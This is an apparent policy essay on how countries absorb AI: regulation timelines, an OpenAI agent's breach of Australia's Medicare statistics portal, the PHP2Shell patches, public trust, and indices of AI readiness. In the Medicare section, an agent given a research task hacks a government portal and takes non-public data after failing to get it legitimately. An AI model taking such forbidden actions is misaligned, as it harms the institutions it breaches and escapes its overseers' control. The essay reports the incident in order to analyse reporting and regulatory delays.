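South Korea passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect on January 22, 2026. The government promised not to impose fines for at least a year after that, so companies will have more than two years between the law's passage and any penalties. The delay gives officials time to find mistakes in the rules before they punish anyone, but also weakens the law's deterrent effect at first.

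**The United States** has spent much of its effort deciding who should make AI rules. It had no comprehensive federal AI law as of August 15, 2026, according to Prabhakar and colleagues. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

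Supporters of federal preemption, which means overriding state law, argue that companies cannot follow fifty different sets of rules. A single federal law could be easier to correct than fifty state laws. But blocking state laws without replacing them stops states from discovering what works and leaves no rules to correct. The dispute also leaves companies unsure which existing laws will survive.

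Congress can act faster on a narrow problem. A federal law of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and gave platforms a year to set up a removal process. The ban on publishing such images therefore predated the Grok scandal, although the law does not ban the systems that make them.

### The Medicare breach in Australia

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system. Documents later tabled in parliament make it possible to see where the time went. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates:

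| What happened | Date | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Agent breaks into the portal | June 19 | – |
| OpenAI has recorded the incident | By August 12 | Up to 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | September 10 | 29 |
| Prime minister's office and national cyber officials learn of it | September 19 | 9 |
| Government publishes recommendations | November 10 | 52 |

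OpenAI had asked an internal AI agent without the usual safeguards to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then hacked the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

The Australian prime minister's office learned of the breach after 92 days, and the government had apparently heard nothing for the first 83. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach, in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and another four weeks to report it. A reporting deadline could have removed most of those four weeks, but it can't make a company report a breach it hasn't noticed.

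The nine days the government itself took had simpler causes. OpenAI emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and nobody read the message for almost 36 hours. Services Australia had a security center working around the clock but checked the inbox only once a day. A weekend followed, and the security team confirmed the flaw on September 15. A direct contact for AI companies and a rule about when to alert ministers would fix much of this without legislation.

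Australia's political response has been reasonably fast. On September 25, The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026) reported plans for new AI laws from 2027. After a rapid review, the government accepted 18 recommendations in November. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) quotes the recommendation on mandatory reporting, which is only that the government "consider" it, although The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) describes it as decided. The government kept the review's findings secret, so outsiders cannot check whether the recommendations address what went wrong.

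The penalties could make detection worse if the government designs them badly. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports plans for a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties". The review also suggested options for a new offence of failing to prevent such incidents. OpenAI discovered this breach by searching its own records, and companies have less reason to search if every discovery leads to a prosecution. Heavier penalties for hiding an incident or reporting it late would avoid much of this problem. American aviation similarly offers pilots some protection from punishment when they promptly report their own unintentional mistakes.

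Governments can issue guidance much sooner than they can pass laws. On August 10, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had altered an Australian gym's booking system and removed another customer from a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, published a notice about it the next day. Such a notice is not binding, but it warns other users while legislators are still deciding what to do.

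### The emergency PHP fixes

PHP is a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. In October 2026 its maintainers released emergency fixes for two serious flaws, known together as PHP2Shell. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) reports that an outside audit had pointed to one of them in 2024. The security team worked by consensus and could not agree on a fix, because every option risked breaking other software or slowing it down. Work stopped and restarted for months. At the time, nobody knew how to use the flaw to take over a server, and few people understood that part of PHP well enough to repair it.

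AI tools ended the delay by helping researchers discover how dangerous the flaws were. The security firm Calif reported the flaws on August 11, 2026. The maintainers, who had failed to reach a decision for about two years, then treated the problem as urgent and released fixes 71 days later, on October 21. *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that supports the language, called the earlier delay "a structural failure". The foundation has promised that fixes stuck on hard trade-offs will reach its leaders much sooner.

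In the last few days before the release, Calif accidentally published a video showing an attack, rumors spread, and the foundation brought the release forward by a day. One company then published the fix early, which let attackers study it before most users could install it. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempted attacks to October 17.

Governments responded quickly once the flaws were public. *US agencies urge fixes for programming language flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that American agencies urged organizations to install the fixes the same day. *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* (Greig, 2026) reports that on October 26 the federal cybersecurity agency CISA listed the flaws as under attack and gave civilian agencies until that Thursday to install the fixes. But CISA counts failed attempts as attacks and would not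 say whether any had succeeded. Two security companies had announced successful attacks and then withdrawn the claims.

Whittaker (2026) concludes in *PHP had a rough week for security* that the world largely avoided a wave of mass hacking. This could mean the response worked, or the flaws were harder to exploit than people feared. Irei (2026) raises the possibility in *PHP2Shell postmortem* that the industry overreacted. Hundreds of websites went offline on the day of the release, which did real harm, but officials had to decide before they could know how bad the attacks would be.

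People also don't always install a fix after it is released. One analysis found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions too old to receive the fixes. Cisco's security researchers suggested that about half of the vulnerable systems might never get a fix. CISA can order federal agencies to update, but not a small business with an old website. A country with excellent officials would still be exposed if much of its software was unmaintained.

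### Instability and capture by industry

Companies need some confidence that rules will last. A firm that spent heavily to meet the EU's August 2026 deadline gained little from being ready on time, while a rival that did nothing got another sixteen months. If this happens often, companies will learn to wait for the next delay. The EU tried to limit the uncertainty. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission had proposed tying the start of the duties to whether standards were ready, but the final text sets fixed dates. Companies can now plan, but if the standards are late again, the EU will need another law to move the dates.

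A state can reverse its rules after every election without getting better at correcting their flaws. President Trump revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI in January 2025, less than fifteen months after it was issued. He did so because the government and its priorities had changed, before anyone could know much about the order's long-term effects.

Legislators can combine stability with correction by fixing the main duty in law and letting specialists update the details. Companies then know what they will have to achieve, even if the tests change. The steamboat law of 1852 partly followed this approach by having its supervising inspectors meet every year to agree on common rules.

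But this gives more power to specialists, and so to whoever influences them. Economists call it "regulatory capture" when an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. Agile regulation is especially vulnerable because sandboxes, quick consultations and hiring from industry all bring officials closer to companies. American aviation regulators let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX, two of which later crashed. That saved time and made use of Boeing's expertise, but it left regulators with a poor understanding of the system that caused the crashes.

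A captured regulator can be hard to tell from one that is correcting a mistake, since both may relax a rule after companies complain. Published evidence helps to distinguish them. Anyone can check the EU's claim that technical standards were late, but its case for weakening a duty on companies to ensure that their staff understand AI is harder to assess. The regulation cites complaints from companies and the burden on small firms, but doesn't estimate what the duty had achieved in the eighteen months it applied. A regulator with its own technical staff could have measured both the duty's burden and its benefits, and would have depended less on what companies told it.

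## Institutional trust and public consent as a limit on AI adoption

Even a good safety rule does little to reassure people who distrust the government behind it. How much such distrust limits a country's gains from AI seems to depend on what people are asked to consent to. Americans use AI a great deal even though they tell pollsters it worries them, but local opposition has stopped data centers worth many billions of dollars.

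### How trust helps a technology spread

Trust in institutions most directly affects whether people accept AI and give it accurate information. Patients who don't trust a hospital to check its software may refuse to let a doctor use AI in their care, or may withhold information.

AI adoption also depends on communities accepting the infrastructure it needs. A data center's benefits go mostly to people elsewhere, while its neighbors get the noise, the power lines and perhaps higher electricity bills. If residents doubt that the developer will keep its promises or that the council will enforce them, they have good reason to oppose the project.

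Finally, voters have to put up with losses for a while, expecting compensation later. Suppose AI will cost a worker an amount L, and the government promises to pay C afterwards. If the worker thinks the probability of being paid is p, accepting is worthwhile on average only if C is greater than L/p. For a loss of $10,000, a worker who is 90% sure of being paid needs a promise of about $11,100, while one who thinks the chance is 25% needs $40,000. Distrust therefore raises the compensation a government must promise, eventually beyond what it can afford.

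Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews tested a similar idea in *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012) with a survey experiment on reforms to the American public pension system. People supported reforms less when the benefits came later, mainly because they doubted that the benefits would ever arrive. The experience of American workers displaced by Chinese imports shows that such doubts can be reasonable. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports a survey by the public relations firm Edelman in which 54% of low-income workers expected AI to leave them behind, compared with 31% of high-income workers. In Britain and the United States, over 65% of low-income workers expected this.

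### What surveys find in different countries

Polls on trust measure several different things. Edelman (2026) averages the percentages of people who trust business, government, the media and nongovernmental organizations. Among 28 countries, China and the United Arab Emirates had the highest score and Japan the lowest. In a separate poll of five countries, Edelman (2025) asked people to rate their feelings about the growing use of AI on a five-point scale. It counted the top two answers as embracing AI's growing use and the bottom two as rejecting it.

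Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* comes closer than either of those questions to whether a government can manage AI. It reports that 54% of people across 30 countries trust their government to regulate AI responsibly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of data on AI, gives the results by country. Singapore ranked first, at 81%, and the United States ranked last. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covers 25 countries and uses the word "effectively" instead of "responsibly" in its question.

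| Survey | Sample | Subject of the question | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman, 2026 | 28 countries | Trust in four kinds of institution | 80% | 47% |
| Edelman, November 2025 | 5 countries | Growing use of AI | 54% embrace, 10% reject | 17% embrace, 49% reject |
| Ipsos, spring 2025 | 23,216 adults in 30 countries | Own government regulating AI responsibly | No figure | 31% |
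| Pew Research Center, spring 2025 | 25 countries | Own country regulating AI effectively | Not in the survey | 44% |

The two American figures for regulation differ by 13 points, although both surveys are from the same spring. The wording may explain some of the difference, since a person could think a government capable but irresponsible, or the reverse. How the pollsters recruited respondents may also explain some of it. A ten-point gap between countries in different surveys therefore means little. The gap between Singapore and the United States is much stronger evidence of a real difference, because it is 50 points and comes from a single survey.

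The data also lack the most important comparison, between Chinese and American trust in government to regulate AI. Ipsos asked Chinese respondents whether AI is exciting, but its chart on trust in government regulation leaves out China. Claims that Chinese people trust their government to manage AI far more than Americans trust theirs are based on questions about institutions in general or AI in general.

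Evidence that trust leads people to use AI is mixed. The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries, asking among other things whether they rely on AI's output when making decisions. Stanford HAI reports that over 80% of employees in China, India and Nigeria said they regularly used AI at work, and trust there was similarly high. In most of North America and Europe, about half used it and 40–48% trusted it. But the survey was conducted online, and the Nigerian respondents were unusually urban and educated. In data on whole populations, AI use is higher in richer countries, where trust is generally lower.

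Americans have also grown more worried while using AI more. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that the share of adults who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in June 2025. Only 10% were more excited than concerned, yet over 60% said they interacted with AI at least several times a week. Fortune (2025) describes acceptance of AI in the three rich countries that Edelman polled as closely linked to trust, but trusting AI and welcoming it are nearly the same attitude, so the link is weak evidence about behavior.

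### Why reported trust is high in China and low in the United States

Fear is an obvious explanation for China's high scores. Researchers can check for it with a list experiment, in which they give one group of people a list of harmless statements and another group the same list plus a sensitive one, and ask everyone only how many they agree with. The difference between the two averages gives the share who agree with the sensitive statement, without anyone having to admit it. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024), by Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick, reports that over 90% of people supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50–70% did in list experiments.

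That suggests an overstatement of 20 to 40 points, at least on the most sensitive subject in Chinese politics. If Edelman's figure for government were 25 points too high and the other three were accurate, China's score would fall from 80 to about 74. If all four were 25 points too high, it would fall to 55, and if all four were 33 points too high, it would fall to the American level. An overstatement that large is possible, but it seems unlikely for trust in business. Questions about AI itself are probably safer to answer honestly, so the gap in enthusiasm for AI is likely to be mostly real.

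Fear also can't explain why India and Indonesia, which hold competitive elections, scored 74 and 73, or why Japan scored 38. People in countries with fast-growing incomes tend to report more trust, and many of them have seen new technology improve their lives within a few years. The American score follows a long decline in trust in government. In the early 1960s, about three-quarters of Americans told pollsters they trusted the federal government to do what is right most of the time. Fewer than a quarter do now, and most of that decline happened before chatbots became a public concern.

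Censorship can produce sincere trust as well as false survey answers. People who rarely read about regulators' failures may sincerely think well of them, and will probably use AI as willingly as people with better reasons to trust them. But a government that suppresses complaints may learn of discontent very late. In November 2022, protests against China's strict COVID-19 restrictions broke out in many cities, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within about two weeks. Earlier surveys had given little sign of such widespread discontent.

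High trust at home doesn't carry over to other countries. In the Pew Research Center survey, a median of 27% of adults trusted China to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 53% for the European Union. A country that wants others to adopt its AI systems or rules would also need some of their trust.

### How much data center construction Americans have stopped

The American backlash of 2025 and 2026 is a good test of whether distrust can slow a leader in AI. Campaigners have been well organized. According to Fortune (2026), the number of active groups opposing data centers rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that growth had nearly stopped by the second quarter, with 843 groups active.

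It is harder to say how much opponents of data centers have stopped, because most of the widely quoted figures combine blocked projects with delayed ones. These figures come from Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI company 10a Labs. Its early report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, separated the two, finding that opponents had blocked $18 billion of projects over two years and delayed another $46 billion. The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026) gives the combined total for 2025, and Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) covers the first quarter of 2026.

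Two other organizations, Relae and Heatmap, count only cancellations. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports Relae's figures for the third quarter of 2026. Local governments formally rejected seven projects and ended four more through zoning bans, and developers withdrew another five. Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) puts the value of cancellations that quarter at twice as much.

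| Count | Period | What it includes | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or delayed | – | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Relae | July–September 2026 | Canceled | 16 | $64 billion |
| Heatmap | July–September 2026 | Canceled | – | $130 billion |
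| Heatmap | January–September 2026 | Canceled | – | $260 billion |

Heatmap thinks its figure is too low because only about 60% of projects disclose their costs and the figure leaves out some projects that state moratoriums have stalled. If Relae is right about the third quarter and the earlier quarters were similarly overstated, the total for the year would be closer to $130 billion. Both sources agree that cancellations are increasing.

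These are large sums, but they don't show how much AI capacity the country has lost. Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Face 'Arc of Outrage,' But Consultant Has a Plan* counts about $3 trillion of American data center projects scheduled to start construction between 2026 and 2030, so even $260 billion would be only about 9% of that total. A developer that fails in one county can try another, and some of the canceled proposals might have failed anyway for lack of money or electricity. The largest technology companies still expect to spend over $800 billion this year.

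Converting dollars into computing power is also unreliable. A gigawatt of AI data center costs very roughly $40–50 billion with its chips and $12 billion without them. The same $260 billion could therefore represent 5 to 6.5 gigawatts or more than 20, depending on whether each developer's announced figure included chips. Heatmap reported in January 2026 that the 25 projects canceled in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts.

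Data center construction has other problems besides public opposition. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that 30–50% of the 140 projects due to open in 2026, which total 16 gigawatts, would be late. *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (Axios, 2026) reports that up to 11 gigawatts showed no sign of construction in February, although a data center usually takes 12 to 18 months to build. Sightline Climate also blamed shortages of power and grid equipment, and nobody has separated these delays from the ones that opponents caused. Public opposition has clearly led to the cancellation of several gigawatts of proposals, but its effect on the capacity that comes into use is unknown, and so far is probably much smaller than the headlines suggest.

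The effect could grow as opposition moves from individual projects into law. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) lists places that have acted before any developer applied. Independence County in Arkansas, for example, imposed a moratorium until 2031 to protect its water supply. Texas paused new grid connections while it audited projects, and New York introduced the first statewide moratorium on the largest data centers. Seventeen ballot measures advanced during the 2026 elections, though there was little evidence that the issue consistently decided who won.

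Some of this opposition doesn't come from distrust, since residents may believe everything a developer tells them and still not want the noise. But secrecy has made the opposition worse. Some developers had local officials sign nondisclosure agreements, so residents learned of projects late and without the terms. Several states have responded by restricting such agreements or by changing how utilities divide the cost of new power lines. In those states, opposition has helped governments find and fix a problem, which may make the next project easier to approve.

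### School bans and the bill to ban superintelligence

Public bodies can also refuse AI on behalf of the people they serve. Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026) that the two largest American school districts had stopped students from using generative AI. New York City's ban applies to elementary and middle schools, and the Los Angeles moratorium applies to every student.

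These bans will reduce adoption among millions of children, but they aren't necessarily a failure of governance. Stanford researchers reviewed 1,686 papers on AI in education and found only 52 that could test cause and effect, according to Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (2026). A district that waits for better evidence may avoid an expensive mistake. Software bans are also easy to reverse, while a canceled data center takes much longer to replace. New York City blocked ChatGPT on school devices in January 2023 and reversed the decision four months later.

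In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much broader restriction, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would prohibit AI far more capable than people, as well as systems with certain traits that might lead to it, and would pause work on advanced AI. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the list of traits would cover systems already in use. The bill has not become law, and Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

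The bill matters here because it targets frontier AI. If enough voters came to distrust both AI companies and the agencies that oversee them, a country could lose its technical lead through its own legislation. American opinion is still some way from that point. In a survey across all 50 states cited by Stanford HAI, 41% of people worried that federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, 27% worried that it would go too far, and the rest weren't sure. Wanting stricter rules is very different from wanting a ban, and prompt regulation might reduce support for one.

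### Trust and preparedness during COVID-19

The pandemic showed, in nearly every country at once, how trust affects a state's response to a sudden disruption. In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (*The Lancet*, 2022), Thomas Bollyky and colleagues compared estimated infections and deaths across 177 countries from January 2020 to September 2021. They adjusted the estimates for conditions that governments could not quickly change, such as population age, income and altitude.

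Scores for pandemic preparedness had no meaningful relationship with either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. The United States ranked first in the world on one of these scores in 2019. Countries where people trusted the government and each other had fewer infections, though not a lower death rate among the infected. Among middle-income and rich countries, those with more trust also vaccinated more of their people.

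Bollyky and colleagues calculated how many fewer infections there would have been if these relationships were causal and every country had at least Denmark's level of trust. Danish levels of trust in government would have reduced infections worldwide by about 13%. Danish levels of trust between people, which a government can do less to influence, would have reduced them by about 40%.

The study can't show that trust was the cause. A competent and honest government might both earn trust and control a disease well, and the study did find that less corrupt countries had fewer infections. The finding on preparedness is also disputed. In 2023, Jorge Ledesma and colleagues, several of whom had worked on one of the preparedness scores, found that countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths after the researchers adjusted for age and unreported deaths.

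The result is also difficult to apply to AI because employers make many of the decisions about AI, and a worker who distrusts a new system may have to use it anyway. Controlling a virus, by contrast, depended on what hundreds of millions of people did every day, often where nobody could check. Vaccination is the closer comparison because it depended on people voluntarily accepting an unfamiliar technology on the word of experts. AI in medicine and schools resembles vaccination more than AI in a warehouse does.

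### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Distrust has kept a new technology out of a rich region before, as with genetically modified crops in Europe. In March 1996, the British government admitted that "mad cow disease" had probably spread to people through beef, after years of assuring the public that beef was safe. American farmers began growing genetically modified soybeans commercially that year, and the first shipments reached Europe in the autumn. Many Europeans then heard similar assurances about modified food from similar officials. *Worlds Apart?* (Gaskell et al., 1999) compared public opinion in Europe and the United States and suggested that Americans accepted the crops more readily partly because they trusted their regulators more.

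Between October 1998 and May 2004, the European Union approved no new genetically modified crops. A World Trade Organization panel later found that it had delayed approvals unduly, but the ruling didn't make consumers more willing to buy the products. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina, citing a lack of acceptance in Europe. Since 2015 EU members have been free to ban cultivation, and most have banned it in at least part of their territory. Spain still grows one type of modified maize. In the United States, modified varieties cover more than 90% of the land planted with maize and soybeans.

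The case shows that distrust of one technology can spread to another that has little to do with it, and can outlast the original scandal by decades. A serious failure of AI in one public service might similarly turn people against its use in others.

Europe's rejection of genetically modified crops also shows that a region can reject a technology without losing much standing. Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 earlier studies in 2014 and found that modified crops had raised yields by 22% and farmers' profits by 68% on average, with larger gains in developing countries. Europe gave up some of these gains, but farming is a small part of its economy, and it kept importing modified soy for animal feed. A region that rejected a general-purpose technology such as AI would lose far more, and the rejection would probably be harder to sustain. The early modified crops mostly benefited farmers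 and seed companies, so shoppers lost little by refusing them, whereas many people who dislike AI find it useful.

### Whether trust comes first

Trust can result from handling a disruption well, so a high trust score may be a sign of past success more than a cause of future success. *The Political Scar of Epidemics* (Aksoy, Eichengreen and Saka, 2020) provides evidence of this. People who lived through an epidemic between the ages of 18 and 25 had less confidence in their political leaders and institutions for many years afterwards. The loss was greater where the government was weak and probably handled the epidemic badly.

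Experience with AI seems to matter in a similar way. According to Edelman's *Top 10 Findings* (2025), trust in four countries was 36 to 45 points higher among people whom AI had helped to understand complex ideas. Among employees who felt that AI made their jobs more secure, 50% embraced it, compared with 21% of those who felt less secure. But people who already liked AI may have been readier to notice its benefits. Puzzlingly, the poll also found that 43% of employees who expected AI to do their current job soon were enthusiastic about it, compared with 26% of those who didn't. Perhaps they were heavier users, or expected to move to something better.

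Public trust in government probably affects AI adoption and is affected by it. A trusted government can introduce AI with less resistance, and if the results are good, people will trust it with the next step. A distrusted government faces more resistance, and each failure makes consent harder to win. This favors countries that already have trust, but others could build it by starting with uses where people can see the benefit for themselves and can easily go back to a human if something goes wrong.

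More trust isn't always better, however. From 1999 the British Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon, whose faults made money appear to be missing from local branches. Courts presumed that the computer was working properly unless someone could show otherwise, and they convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in those branches. Many had complained about the software for years. Parliament overturned most of the convictions only in 2024. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that we should aim to trust the people and institutions that deserve it, rather than to increase trust in general. On that view, a country where half the public doubts its AI systems and can get officials to investigate may find its mistakes sooner than one where almost everyone is satisfied.

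## Measuring absorptive capacity and testing whether it matters

A direct test of the claim would score many countries on absorptive governance capacity and check whether the high scorers later gained more from AI. No existing index is suitable for this test. The best-known ones mix a country's ability to absorb AI with its wealth, its use of AI or its research, which the test has to measure separately.

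### What a usable measure needs

If a country's absorptive capacity score rises with its income, the score can't be used to show that absorptive capacity is more than wealth. Including AI use in the score makes the argument circular, since a country would count as good at absorbing AI because it had already absorbed some. If the score includes AI research, a country with strong AI companies may score higher than its absorptive capacity warrants, and nobody can tell whether the companies or the capacity helped it.

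The measure also has to cover how a country deals with harm, which counts of broadband lines and engineering degrees leave out.

### Preparedness and governance indices

Melina (2024), in *Mapping the World's Readiness for Artificial Intelligence Shows Prospects Diverge*, introduced the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, which covers 174 economies. It is the average of four scores. They cover a country's digital infrastructure, its workers' skills and labor market policies, its innovation and openness to other economies, and its regulation. Each score is itself an average of several indicators. As the IMF's *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)* explains, the compilers first convert each indicator x to a common scale:

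(x − xₘᵢₙ) / (xₘₐₓ − xₘᵢₙ)

The lowest country on an indicator gets 0 and the highest gets 1.

This simple averaging produces some odd weights. Fixed telephone lines, one of ten indicators in their group, make up 2.5% of the index, slightly more than programs such as retraining, which are one of eleven in theirs and make up about 2.3%. No indicator measures public trust. Research spending makes up about 4%, and so do publications and patents on AI and other frontier technologies, so the index includes some frontier capability even though the IMF says it is about preparing to adopt AI, not leading in invention. The IMF also advises against using the index to rank countries, because several indicators are opinions, and accepts that nobody is yet sure which institutions AI will require.

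Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, publishes the Government AI Readiness Index, which covers the use of AI in public services. The 2024 edition scored 188 governments on 40 indicators in three groups: government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. The technology group includes the number of AI start-ups worth over $1 billion, which is closer to frontier capability than to absorption. The government group alone would be more useful than the full index, but governments score points in it for having a national AI strategy, which they can publish without carrying out.

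The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators don't cover AI, which avoids two of the three problems. They combine the opinions of experts, firms and households on six subjects. The most relevant are government effectiveness, which includes the quality of public services and the civil service, and regulatory quality, which here means rules that help private business develop. A country could score well on regulatory quality while taking years to correct a mistake. The scores also rise strongly with income. Marcus Kurtz, a political scientist, and Andrew Schrank, a sociologist, argued in 2007 that people rate a government more highly when the economy has been growing. If so, good ratings may partly result from growth.

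RAND's work on national competitiveness also set out to define measurable indicators of success. An annex to it, *Trends Shaping the Emergent Paradigm* (Mazarr, Dale-Huang and Sargent, 2024), collects American figures that are closer to actual performance. For example, 94% of federal information technology projects between about 2003 and 2013 ran late, went over budget or failed completely. The House of Representatives held 254 hearings on the details of legislation in 2015–16, down from 937 in 1989–90. The country grew much richer over that period, so the hearings figure at least is not just a measure of wealth. But a test would need the same figures for other countries, and some are ambiguous. Federal regulations have grown longer, for instance, which could mean that agencies are slow and overloaded or that they are keeping up with new problems.

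A purpose-built measure could follow the three components more closely. For labor transition, it could use the share of laid-off workers who, two years later, earn nearly as much as they did before. For regulatory agility, it could use the number of months governments take to correct a rule after there is good evidence that it has failed. Trust is harder to measure, but researchers could look at whether people follow official advice when they are free to ignore it. Records from before 2022 would be best, because generative AI could not have affected them. Collecting comparable records would take years, and many countries don't have them.

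### Measures of actual use

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates something much simpler, the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during the quarter. The company starts with anonymous data from its own software and adjusts for each country's devices, internet access and population. The measure doesn't distinguish someone who asked a chatbot one question from someone who works with AI all day.

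Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) lists more limits. The figures leave out AI features inside other software, coverage of parts of China is weak, and some countries get a regional average instead of their own estimate. In Microsoft's data, twelve West African countries, including Ghana and Niger, all have exactly 10.1%. MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) reports coverage of 147 economies, but because some share a regional average, a statistical test would have far fewer than 147 independent measurements. Microsoft's estimates and the IMF's index also both use internet access, so they would be correlated to some extent even if preparedness had no effect on AI use.

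Anthropic's Economic Index uses records of conversations with Claude. The September 2025 edition divided each country's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population, which gave about 4.6 for Singapore, 3.6 for the United States and 0.27 for India. On that measure Americans used Claude about 13 times as much per person as Indians did, but in Microsoft's data the share of people using AI is less than twice as high in the United States as in India. The results differ partly because Anthropic measures the amount of use while Microsoft counts users. Claude may also be less popular in India than other chatbots. The index also sorts conversations by task, which helps show how people use AI at work. It has no figure for China because Anthropic doesn't offer Claude there.

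AI use can also rise for reasons that have little to do with a country's institutions. South Korea's share rose from 25.9% in the first half of 2025 to 37.1% in early 2026. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) attributes the rise in 2025 to government policy, a craze for AI-generated images in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli, and American models that had become much better at Korean. On questions from South Korea's university entrance exam, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. A country's measured AI use therefore partly reflects how capable other countries' frontier models are.

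### Six countries compared

Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025) announced separate indices for frontier models, infrastructure and use. The first edition found frontier-level models in only seven countries: the United States, China, South Korea, France, Britain, Canada and Israel. The table below combines that finding with Microsoft's figures for AI use in the first quarter of 2026, the preparedness scores in IndiaAI's *IMF's new AI Preparedness Index tracks 174 economies including India*, and approximate World Bank income figures.

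| Country | Frontier models, 2025 | IMF preparedness, 2023 | People using generative AI, early 2026 | GDP per head, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Leader | 0.77 | 31.3% | $86,000 |
| China | Months behind | 0.63 | 16.4% | $13,000 |
| Singapore | None | 0.80 | 63.4% | $91,000 |
| Denmark | None | 0.78 | 31.2% | $72,000 |
| India | None | 0.49 | 17.6% | $2,700 |
| United Arab Emirates | None | – | 70.1% | $50,000 |

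AI use has risen since then. IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) reports that 33.0% of working-age people in the United States used AI in the second quarter of 2026, and the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026) reports 64.3% for Singapore and 73.3% for the United Arab Emirates.

The United States and Denmark have almost the same level of AI use, although the United States leads the world in AI models and Denmark has no frontier models. Microsoft concludes from the American figures that leading in models and infrastructure does not by itself bring broad adoption.

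The preparedness scores don't explain much either. Singapore scores only 0.02 higher than Denmark but has twice the share of users. Across the five countries with a score, preparedness correlates at 0.997 with the logarithm of GDP per head. Five hand-picked countries prove little, but a measure so closely correlated with income would be nearly useless in a test that controls for income. The World Bank notes that high-income countries also dominate the top of the full index, though some countries score higher than their economic structure would predict.

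Microsoft's figure for AI use in China may be badly wrong. The China Internet Network Information Center, an official body, counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or over a third of the population. That is more than twice Microsoft's figure and would put China ahead of the United States at the time. The two sources' methods are too different for a fair comparison, so it is uncertain which country was ahead. A survey that asks the same questions in every country would be a better check. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports on one by Gallup, which also found that adoption varied widely across 37 countries.

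The United Arab Emirates shows why high use of AI is weak evidence of an ability to manage its harms. Microsoft attributes the country's high use to an early start, including having a minister for AI since 2017. But most workers there are foreigners whose right to stay usually depends on having a job. If AI displaced a large number of them, many would have to leave, and other countries would have to handle much of the labor transition.

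### The regression that would test the claim

A regression estimates how much each of several factors contributes to an outcome while holding the others constant. The claim needs something like

Y = β₀ + β₁C + β₂A + β₃(C × A) + β₄ ln(income) + error

Y is a later outcome, such as the change in a country's share of world output over fifteen years. It should not be AI use, because the claim is about what countries gain from AI. C is frontier capability and A is absorptive governance capacity, both measured at the start on a scale where 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The product C × A lets the effect of each depend on the level of the other, so the marginal benefit of absorptive capacity is β₂ + β₃C.

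| Result | What it would support |
|---|---|
| β₂ is close to zero once income is included | For an average country, absorption adds little, or is wealth under another name |
| β₂ is positive but no larger than β₁ | Absorption also matters |
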